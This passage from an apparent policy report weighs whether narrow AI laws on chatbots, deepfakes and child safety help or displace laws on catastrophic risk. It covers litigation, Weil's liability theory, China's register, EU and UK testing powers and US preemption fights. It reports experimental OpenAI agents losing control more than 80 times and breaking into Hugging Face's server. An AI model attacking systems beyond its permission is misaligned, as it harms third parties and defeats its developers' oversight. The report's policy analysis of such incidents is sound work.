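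But two of the questions in *Garcia* hardly arise here. Whether a chatbot app is a product matters little, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing. Breaking into a server also isn't speech on any ordinary view. Bonta could therefore have brought this case even if Garcia had lost hers and California had never passed a companion law.

The doctrines are also much older than AI. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and California officials have used the doctrine against the makers of lead paint. Attorneys general may have gained experience, outside lawyers and confidence that voters approve from the chatbot suits, but those suits didn't supply the legal basis.

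The court orders California seeks may matter more than the penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum total depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about two minutes, if the court counted only the 80 known losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had relied on false assurances. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful.

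To comply with an order about testing, OpenAI would probably isolate its experiments better, monitor them more closely and report failures sooner. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access. These precautions would not make the models less capable, but they would make accidents inside the company less likely, which few consumer laws do. They might also slow research somewhat.

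OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If an order binds only OpenAI, competitors can keep training as before, and some engineers frustrated by the order may join them. The nonprofits avoid this by suing five companies at once. But they are asking a state judge to stop an industry under a law written for unfair business practices, and most judges would want a legislature to decide that.

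### Weil's case for liability before a catastrophe

Lawsuits usually follow harm, which is a weakness if the harm is a pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. A company can't pay for millions of deaths, and there may be nobody left to sue it. A developer can lose no more than everything it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 trillion or $200 trillion.

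In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing dangerous models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A company would then be liable for the harm it caused even if it had been careful. He proposes this because ordinary negligence law requires a victim to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Nobody yet knows how to make a very advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still create a large risk. Courts also rarely ask whether the company should have built the model at all.

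The remaining harms are those for which nobody could collect damages. Weil proposes making defendants pay for the risk of such harms early, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would drop that requirement and set the amount according to the risk of the larger disaster.

Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the same release has a 1% chance of a smaller accident of the same type, with $5 million in damage. For the developer to face the full expected cost, a court would have to add the following amount to its bill after the smaller accident:

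$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

If the developer expects courts to do this, it has a reason to delay the release unless releasing now is worth at least $100 million more than waiting. The scheme is meant to deter developers before any catastrophe occurs. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that small companies couldn't avoid paying by going bankrupt.

The largest obstacle in American law is the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in the example is 2,000 times the compensation. At nine times, the court could add only $45 million. With a 1% chance of the accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $450,000 for a risk valued at $100 million. Weil's supporters could point out that the Supreme Court has let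 juries consider harm that could have happened, but that probably wouldn't justify an award this large.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more. The scheme also collects nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

Insurance also has limits. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This supports Weil's premise that ordinary compensation fails for the worst outcomes. It also means that compulsory insurance can cover only the lower part of the risk.

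Weil's theory helps distinguish between the lawsuits, since extra damages make sense where a small harm has the same cause as a possible larger one. The Hugging Face intrusion fits well, because the failures that let agents attack one company could let more capable agents attack a power grid. A chatbot that flatters a suicidal teenager fits less well, although both cases involve a model doing something its developer didn't want. So even a court that adopted Weil's whole scheme would add little to the damages in most chatbot cases.

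A judge can issue a court order before anyone dies, which avoids the problem of collecting damages. That may be why the states and nonprofits rely so heavily on court orders. It is hard to persuade a judge to act on a risk that hasn't yet produced much harm, but the intrusion is far better evidence of such a risk than a forecast.

### China's algorithm register

China has the longest record of reusing legal tools outside the courts. Its internet regulator built a filing system for one kind of algorithm and extended it twice in about 17 months.

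| In force | What the rules cover | What happened to the filing system |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, over worries such as unfair pricing, addictive feeds and pressure on delivery workers | Created, with a self-assessment by each company |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes | Reused, along with security assessments |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Reused again, with a separate and stricter filing for language models |

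In each case the duty to file depends on whether a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares tools like the register to scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to build. For example, officials could regulate chatbots less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, partly because companies already had a filing system and procedure to follow.

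The system also became stricter. In 2022, a company had to file within ten working days after launching a recommendation service. For language models, companies in practice need the regulator's acceptance before they open a service to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process.

Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones, so the regulator was trying to keep the models useful as well as control them.

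Most of the risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. It recommends that providers pay attention to longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

The process has delayed some releases. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the authorities cleared it. The company could keep training models during those months.

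There is little sign that the register has had a lasting effect on capability. More than four years after it opened, Chinese developers publish open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI found to be only months behind closed models at hacking. We can't observe how fast these companies would have moved without the rules, and American limits on chips have probably held them back much more than the rules have. But their progress makes it unlikely that the filing system has seriously restrained general capability.

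Further training can remove legally required behaviour from a model with little effect on its underlying abilities. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship. Perplexity found that the model's mathematical and reasoning abilities were about the same afterwards.

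China could still reuse the register to screen for dangerous capabilities by adding hacking or biology tests to the assessment. Companies there already fill in the forms and are used to asking permission, which is not the case in most countries. But when Chinese officials worried about AI hacking tools in October 2026, they proposed export controls instead.

### Testing permissions, reports and inspections

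In the UK, making an indecent image of a child is a crime, even to test whether an AI model can produce one, so responsible developers had to avoid the most direct test. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out such tests. The amendment also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

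The permission removes a reason not to test, and a developer that finds a problem can filter its training data or add safeguards before release. The permission doesn't force anyone to submit a model for testing, although the children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be compulsory.

Extending this permission to hacking would achieve little, because AISI already attacks networks that it built for the purpose and so needs no exemption from criminal law. AISI does lack a guaranteed right to examine unreleased models, among other things. A general power to demand access, even if Parliament first justified it as a measure against child abuse imagery, would be much more useful against larger risks than an exemption.

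California's SB 243 requires annual reports, but they can cover only suicide prevention. The legislature could later amend the statute to also require reports on loss of control or requests for help with weapons.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest inspection powers of these bodies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the office to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, including through its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with OpenAI's annualized revenue could be fined about $1.5 billion.

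The EU's code of practice also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

A recall order could directly restrain the release of a dangerous model. But legislators gave the office these powers with systemic risks already in mind, so the powers don't show that a law about a narrow harm expands to cover larger risks. If anything, the reuse may go the other way, with expertise in general models applied to consumer products. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the Commission wanted the office to also supervise assistants that companies build on their own models.

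The powers are four months old, too new to judge their effect on what developers build. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. It is therefore unclear whether the EU could have used them to inspect the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, the ones California most wanted to know about.

### Whether image checkers can test for hacking or weapons

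Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation decide whether pictures meet a legal definition. The work is distressing and needs training, but each decision can be quick. A test of hacking requires different skills and can take much longer to prepare. AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy network, and its builders had to know how companies defend themselves and how attackers get in.

Testing whether a model helps people make weapons is harder still. Testers usually try to measure how much more a beginner could do with the model than with a search engine, so they need biologists or chemists, and perhaps volunteers to attempt parts of the work. They also have to keep the results secure, since a list of the model's most useful answers could help an attacker.

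Some of what an agency develops to test for one harm can be reused for others. Someone who has learned to get past a model's refusals to make abusive images can try the same methods on questions about viruses. The software that sends thousands of requests to a model and sorts the answers can work for both, and so can agreements about early access and the handling of illegal material. An agency that already had these skills, software and agreements could start testing for other dangers sooner if it hired specialists.

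In the UK, staff and knowledge have mostly moved from larger risks to specific harms. The government set up AISI in 2023 to study the risks of the most advanced models. In February 2025, it announced that the institute would have a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on problems that included AI-made images of child abuse. A body with expertise in models was therefore able to take on a narrower harm, but we know of no image-safety body that has learned to test for cyberattacks.

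This supports people who doubt that consumer agencies can be extended to cover catastrophic risk. They can also point to the need for secrecy. A consumer agency normally explains its decisions in public and proves its cases in open court, while a government that learns of a new way to attack power stations may have to share it with only a few defenders. Judges can seal evidence, but most consumer regulators have little experience with classified material or with the intelligence services that would understand it.

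The slowness of courts and regulators is perhaps the greatest difficulty. Florida's request for an urgent order had been pending for 46 days when Claims Journal reported on it in November. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which means they grow by about a third in 46 days. A regulator that takes two years to finish an investigation may be ruling on a model that nobody uses any more.

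Yet generalist officials have the power to demand answers, which specialist testers often lack. AISI depends largely on developers' cooperation, while California Attorney General Bonta's office used subpoenas. Bonta complains that OpenAI mostly sent blog posts and redacted messages, but his investigation also produced the admission about more than 80 losses of control. His lawyers would probably need outside engineers to work out which of those incidents were harmless and which came close to repeating the Hugging Face incident.

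## Whether narrow laws help or displace laws on catastrophic risk

Officials reuse a register or a court order against a larger danger only if someone first decides that the danger deserves attention. Legislators often make that decision, and their earlier votes may influence it. A senator who has supported a chatbot bill may find it easier to support a bill on dangerous models, or may feel that Congress has dealt with AI and move on to another issue, such as housing.

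The laws on companions and deepfakes change models so little that their effect on later votes could easily matter more than their requirements. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that effect helps.

### The case for stepping stones

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that governments don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms. They argue that a law on present harms gives legislators something to amend when a new threat appears. The same tools can also serve both purposes. If a government screens models before release because some of them discriminate, it is more likely to notice a dangerous one. *Red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, can show both whether the model produces toxic replies and how much dangerous information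 it contains.

Their last argument, about political culture, is that people who recognise one AI risk become more open to recognising others, and that the hard part is getting any AI risk onto the agenda. They also think that fear of catastrophe can bring money and attention to rules on privacy and discrimination.

The Center for AI Safety, a group that works on large-scale risks from AI, took a similar view in its one-page document *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. The document endorses three proposals that others had made to address present harms: legal liability for developers, regulation of training data and design choices, and human oversight of high-risk systems. The first two came from the AI Now Institute, which was writing about harms such as algorithmic bias. The center expected closer oversight of training data to slow capabilities research as well.

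Both arguments depend on rules that apply to models and how companies build them. Tokson and colleagues want oversight at every stage from design to later fine-tuning. But legislators mostly chose reminders, hotline messages and filters, which give regulators no practice in testing models. The argument about shared tools works better for California's Adam's Law, because auditors who examine chatbots for risks to children will at least learn how to get access to a company's records.

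Child-safety advocates say concern about children has drawn attention to AI safety, an effect that doesn't depend on shared tools. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer, for *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, that this concern had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when much of the talk had been about beating China. The article cites polling in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology industry, which gives politicians an easier reason to act than most other AI issues do.

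Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, was more cautious in the same article. He welcomed the attention to children but worried about many separate laws pulling companies in different directions. He would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements for frontier companies that cover risks to children among other risks.

### The case for displacement

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks narrow laws waste a rare opportunity. In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht argues that legislators act on AI when it threatens something voters already care about, for example after a teenager's death. If they respond with age checks and a special mode for children, the most prominent cases may become less visible, and the pressure to act may fade too. That would leave the general problem, which Leicht sees as how persuasive and increasingly capable systems treat everyone who relies on them.

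Leicht also expects narrow rules to help companies shift blame. Once a company has installed an age check, it can respond to a new tragedy by saying that the child lied or the parents were careless. He therefore predicted that developers would support narrow rules on child safety.

He wants advocates to use the attention to push for a broader law, not to drop the issue. He leans towards a law in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private bodies work out how developers must meet them, but he admits that he doesn't know exactly what it should say. This weakens his argument, because public attention may fade while experts are still designing the better bill, which would leave children without protection too.

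The prediction about companies has held up fairly well. Google supported narrow chatbot bills in three states, and OpenAI joined Common Sense Media to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. The point about blame is less certain. In November 2025, before California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect, OpenAI accused Adam Raine of misusing ChatGPT, so a company doesn't need a statute to make that argument. SB 243 also says that its duties add to those under other laws, so a company can't escape a negligence claim just by complying with it. Parents and voters may still find the excuse convincing.

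In 2025, the legislatures of California and New York each passed both a narrow AI law and a frontier one. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier law, in September and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, two weeks later. New York adopted its own companion chatbot law in its 2025–26 budget, and its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, soon afterwards. The simplest version of the displacement argument, that passing one AI law leaves legislators unwilling to pass another, is therefore wrong in the two states where it would matter most.

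Those dates also give little support to the stepping-stone argument, since California's frontier law came first. By September 2026 twelve states had companion laws, while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as having frontier safety laws. The other states may pass frontier laws later. Most of the companion laws haven't taken effect yet, so legislators in those states have had little time to learn from them.

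### Experiments on small steps and attention

Psychologists have studied the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which agreeing to something small makes people more likely to agree to something larger. In an experiment reported in *Compliance Without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a huge, ugly road-safety sign in front of their homes. Of those with no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier been asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

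Later results were much less impressive. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) combined many experiments and found mixed evidence, with some showing the opposite effect. None of this work tested legislatures, where members change, lobbyists intervene and a vote has consequences that putting up a garden sign doesn't. The research gives little reason to assume that a small AI law leads to a larger one.

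Experiments on climate policy come closer to the question. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge" that would enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. People who could also choose the nudge were less likely to support the tax. The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax.

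This is good evidence that a weak measure can displace a strong one, but both climate measures addressed the same problem. A reminder on a companion app and a limit on hacking models address different problems, so someone who understands the difference has no reason to treat the first as a substitute for the second. Displacement is more likely among voters and legislators who see "AI safety" as a single issue, and it may depend on whether supporters of a narrow law exaggerate what it does.

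Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues argue in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018) that early climate measures help when they remove an obstacle to later ones, for example by making clean technology cheaper or creating groups with an interest in stricter rules. A law on AI companions that only requires a reminder removes no such obstacle. A law that requires independent audits might, because it would create auditing firms that could check frontier developers and would profit if Congress required such audits.

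The best-known experiments on AI itself test the reverse worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some read about catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but didn't noticeably reduce their concern about present harms, which still worried them more.

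So people can worry about more than one kind of AI risk at once. This doesn't show that a law on present harms would leave support for a catastrophic-risk law unchanged, because nobody in the experiment learned that the government had solved anything. The researchers also measured opinions, and a legislature has less room for a second issue than public opinion does. If a committee uses its last meeting before a recess for a bill on present harms, it can't use that meeting for a bill on catastrophic risk.

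### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI tested the stepping-stone idea, whether or not it saw its campaign that way. From December 2023 to June 2024, the group campaigned for the supply-chain rules on deepfakes that Miotti and Wasil had designed. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 UK legislators publicly supported its policy, and a motion in the Scottish Parliament backed the group by name. ControlAI also organised an international coalition, mostly of groups outside the field of AI risk, and wrote draft bills for the UK and the US.

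This was a broad coalition for a small organisation to build in seven months, and a campaign about extinction would probably not have attracted the same partners at the time. But ControlAI's own list of achievements includes no statute, and legislators later left out the duties on withdrawable access and cloud customers. The partners had joined to stop deepfakes, so they had little reason to insist on those duties once a simpler law was available.

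A critic who shares ControlAI's concern about extinction later accused it of bad faith, arguing that the campaign exaggerated the danger of deepfakes and that ControlAI mostly wanted to slow AI down. The critic added that if extinction were not a concern, strict regulation of AI to prevent deepfakes would fail any sensible cost-benefit analysis.

Someone who had worked on the campaign denied that it was misleading. They said that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft much easier, and that most people consider fake pornography of real women a serious moral wrong, whatever they think about extinction. They also pointed to the full policy report, which contained the arguments missing from the campaign's home page.

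We can't settle what ControlAI's staff privately cared about most, but the group had openly raised the risk of extinction in other early campaigns. A legislator or partner who looked up the group could have found that it had this second reason to want rules on AI developers. That weakens the accusation of deceit, though a deepfake victim who signed up through the campaign might not have known to look.

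Since March 2025, ControlAI has campaigned openly about how superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, compared with the 64 legislators who supported the deepfake policy.

The comparison suggests that ControlAI lost little by being direct. But the comparison is imperfect, because by 2025 AI had become much more capable and politicians were hearing about it constantly. The earlier campaign may also have helped by introducing the group to legislators who later signed the statement on powerful systems. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that an industry opposes.

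### Child safety in the fight over state laws

American politics offers a better test because Congress and the White House have repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws since 2025. Whoever drafts each proposal has to decide which laws would survive, so the proposals show how much political protection each kind of law has.

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium would have overridden every state law specific to AI and replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with an exception for child safety, but then opposed it because she decided it did too little to protect children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

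California enacted SB 53 about three months later. The moratorium would have blocked that law along with the chatbot laws, so people who opposed the moratorium to protect children also protected the states' power to regulate frontier models. Governors and state legislators also opposed it because they disliked losing their authority. Even so, this is stronger evidence of political spillover than the psychology experiments provide, and the spillover didn't require any legislator to change their mind about catastrophic risk.

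Supporters of preemption then tried to separate the two causes. That autumn, Republicans looked for another way to revive the moratorium (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a federal framework to override state laws, except those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Congress would still have to act. But because of the exception, child-safety groups could expect to keep their laws even if the frontier laws disappeared.

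The law firm Mintz (2026) explains that the exception doesn't protect every state law that refers to children, and that the administration can still object to laws it considers onerous. The administration soon raised such an objection to legislation in Utah.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, wrote a bill that combined child protection with rules on frontier-model risk. Deseret News (2026) reports that HB 286 would have required developers of frontier models to publish risk assessments and child-protection plans, and to report safety incidents to the state's AI office. It would also have protected whistleblowers and allowed civil penalties of up to $3 million. These provisions would not have limited what a model could do, but the duties to assess risk and report incidents resembled those in California's frontier law.

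In the floor debate, Fiefia argued for the whole bill by describing the death of a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), Fiefia blamed the company for rushing the product out to beat a competitor and ignoring its own safety procedures. This example puts the stepping-stone argument in a form that voters can understand. If Adam died for those reasons, the remedy is to make companies follow their safety procedures, and the same remedy applies to a model that can attack a power grid.

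On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The memo calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill" that conflicts with the administration's AI agenda, but gives no other reason for opposing it. According to KUER (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had mentioned national security, but he didn't explain how it was relevant when reporters asked.

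A parents' group, ParentsRISE!, asked the governor and legislative leaders to advance the bill and called it "the bare minimum". The House set it aside without a final vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom it (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

Meanwhile, News From The States reported that other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes were advancing. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that one of Fiefia's own bills that session dealt only with companion chatbots. So he was still interested in broader laws after writing a narrow one.

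This case gives some support to each theory. Concern about children brought parents into a fight over frontier safety plans, as the stepping-stone argument predicts. But that concern didn't protect the frontier duties from the White House, and the state was left with narrower bills. One state bill in one session is limited evidence, and we don't know whether HB 286 would have passed without the memo, or whether a bill with no child-protection plans would have done any worse.

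### What Congress would override

By June 2026, the White House was negotiating a three-year block on state AI regulation (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, was leading the drafting.

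The deal would displace laws on catastrophic risk if its block on state laws covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act. People worried about catastrophe would lose the main state laws on the subject, and children's advocates would get what was offered in return. Free-speech groups objected to the deal for other reasons, and the negotiators hadn't settled the wording.

A few days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a different bargain in a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks that also covered risks from their internal use of models, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

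Under this draft, whether a state law survives would depend on which layer of the product it affects. AI companion laws would probably survive because they mostly govern a finished product. An information sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says the draft would override California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of the duty to mark synthetic images, video and audio under the state's AI Transparency Act. Roll Call reports that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft doesn't distinguish from preemption.

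States would therefore keep the laws that barely affect models and lose the few that might restrain them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because states could not set stricter rules than the federal ones. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

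Obernolte, Trahan and their cosponsors moved partly in that direction in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to a statement carried by Capitol Releases, it would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill.

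Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects because the override would begin immediately and never expire, while the private audit market meant to replace state oversight could take years to develop. The group also warns that loose drafting might let courts apply the override to consumer safety laws, and that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune discussed a stronger draft bill. It would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Companies could appeal to a federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also debating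 whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws. Nobody had published its text by mid-September.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would spare | What it offers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | All laws specific to AI | Laws that apply generally | Almost nothing |
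| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws it considers excessive, if Congress agrees | Some child-safety laws, among others | A federal framework, not yet written |
| White House offer, June 2026 | AI regulation, for three years | Not settled | Online safety laws and age verification |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on use and deployment | Federal safety frameworks |
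| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic risk, permanently | Child safety, privacy, consumer protection, purchasing | Frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws, extent unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care and power to block releases |

Most of these proposals protect child-safety laws more than frontier laws, but that doesn't always mean child safety has displaced catastrophic risk. The House bills would replace state frontier laws with federal ones that apply nationwide, and the Senate draft goes further than any state has. Companies want a single national standard partly because states have passed so many different AI laws, and members of Congress can ask for federal safety duties in return. The number and inconvenience of the narrow laws may therefore have made a federal frontier law more likely.

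However, the Senate also has the most direct example of displacement. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on the catastrophic-risk bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. By late September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the committee would not act before the November election, which left only the short session after it.

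Child safety may not have caused the whole delay. In September Cruz said the two parties still had no agreement on the bill, so the summer session might have achieved nothing. A chairman may also want to postpone a difficult bill and cite a popular cause as the reason. But the episode shows the two kinds of law compete for committee time even when the public supports both.

### Supporting a law for an unstated reason

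Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone may be tempted to support any law that burdens AI companies. For example, a campaigner who considers deepfakes a moderate problem might lobby for strict rules on them in the hope of slowing AI development, but talk to legislators only about the victims.

A campaigner who backs a law against a present harm in order to prevent a catastrophe is being dishonest if they exaggerate the harm, or know that the legislators and victims would object to the real purpose. Concealing the purpose can also lead to bad laws, because legislators can't judge whether it justifies the burden. A legislator might accept checks on every cloud customer to prevent a catastrophe but not to reduce the number of fake images.

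A common reply is that political coalitions always have mixed motives, so rejecting every law that had a supporter with another motive would leave few laws. The economist Bruce Yandle described an extreme case in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), where preachers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and illegal sellers supported them for profit. Companies share the sellers' motive when they endorse chatbot rules that their smaller competitors will struggle to meet.

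The reply is convincing when the public reasons are true and would justify the law on their own. A person can sincerely want to protect women from sexual deepfakes and also hope that the law slows AI. The reply is much less convincing when a law imposes a duty that only the unstated aim could justify.

Concealing a law's aim of reducing catastrophic risk also tends to defeat that aim. Someone has to defend each costly clause during negotiations, and a campaigner who has only talked about deepfakes can't easily explain why a clause matters for autonomous hacking, so legislators remove it. Even if the clause survives, companies will look for the cheapest way to satisfy its wording, and a court will probably interpret it in light of the harm that legislators discussed.

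HB 286 took the opposite approach by openly including duties on both frontier risk and child protection. The White House still opposed it, but nobody could accuse Fiefia of hiding the frontier provisions. Campaigners can also support a narrow bill while saying plainly what it won't do. If the carbon-tax experiments are a guide, telling legislators that a chatbot reminder does nothing about hacking would make them less likely to treat it as a substitute for a law that addresses hacking.

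## Laws on other harms that did or did not restrain a whole technology

Occasionally a law against one harm also greatly reduces another, even when no one had a hidden motive. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, slowed global warming more than the Kyoto Protocol's first binding targets on greenhouse gases were meant to. Most laws have no such effect. Comparing the two kinds of law helps show what an AI law would need in order to restrain dangerous capabilities.

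### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs also trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate about 11,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a country that gave it up to protect the ozone layer also slowed warming.

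*The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) estimated the size of this effect by comparing emissions under the treaty with a scenario in which emissions kept growing by 2–3% a year from 1987. It projected that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing emissions equivalent to 13.3 to 16.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Two things reduce that benefit. Losing ozone cools the planet slightly, so saving it gives up 2.7 to 3.3 billion tonnes' worth of cooling. Manufacturers also replaced some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but do trap heat, and these add another 0.9 billion tonnes. The net benefit at each end of the range is:

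13.3 − 2.7 − 0.9 = 9.7 billion tonnes a year

16.7 − 3.3 − 0.9 = 12.5 billion tonnes a year

The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, aimed in its first period to cut annual emissions to about 2 billion tonnes below what they would otherwise have been. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, achieved a cut roughly five or six times as large. Velders and colleagues calculated that the Montreal Protocol delayed the growth of human-caused heating by 7 to 12 years.

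Later estimates are larger because they look further ahead. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues modelled a world in which CFCs had kept increasing and stronger ultraviolet radiation had damaged plants, so they absorbed less carbon dioxide. That world would have been about 2.5°C hotter by 2100. All such estimates depend on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. Velders and colleagues think governments would almost certainly have included the same chemicals in the Kyoto Protocol, so part of the benefit would have come anyway, but later.

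HFCs are the most instructive part of the story for AI, because a company that switched to them obeyed the law but kept warming the planet. Fortunately for the climate, companies avoided fluorocarbons entirely for about 80% of the use that the treaty prevented, by switching to other chemicals, changing their manufacturing processes or doing without. But HFC use kept growing. IGSD, a group that campaigns on climate policy, publicised a follow-up study in which Velders warned that this growth would threaten efforts to curb climate change. In 2016, governments amended the treaty to phase down HFCs as well, this time with the explicit aim of protecting the climate.

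Moving a CFC factory abroad wouldn't have helped its owner avoid the Montreal Protocol for long. By 2007 the treaty had 191 parties, all but five of the countries the United Nations recognised, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for alternatives.

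### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

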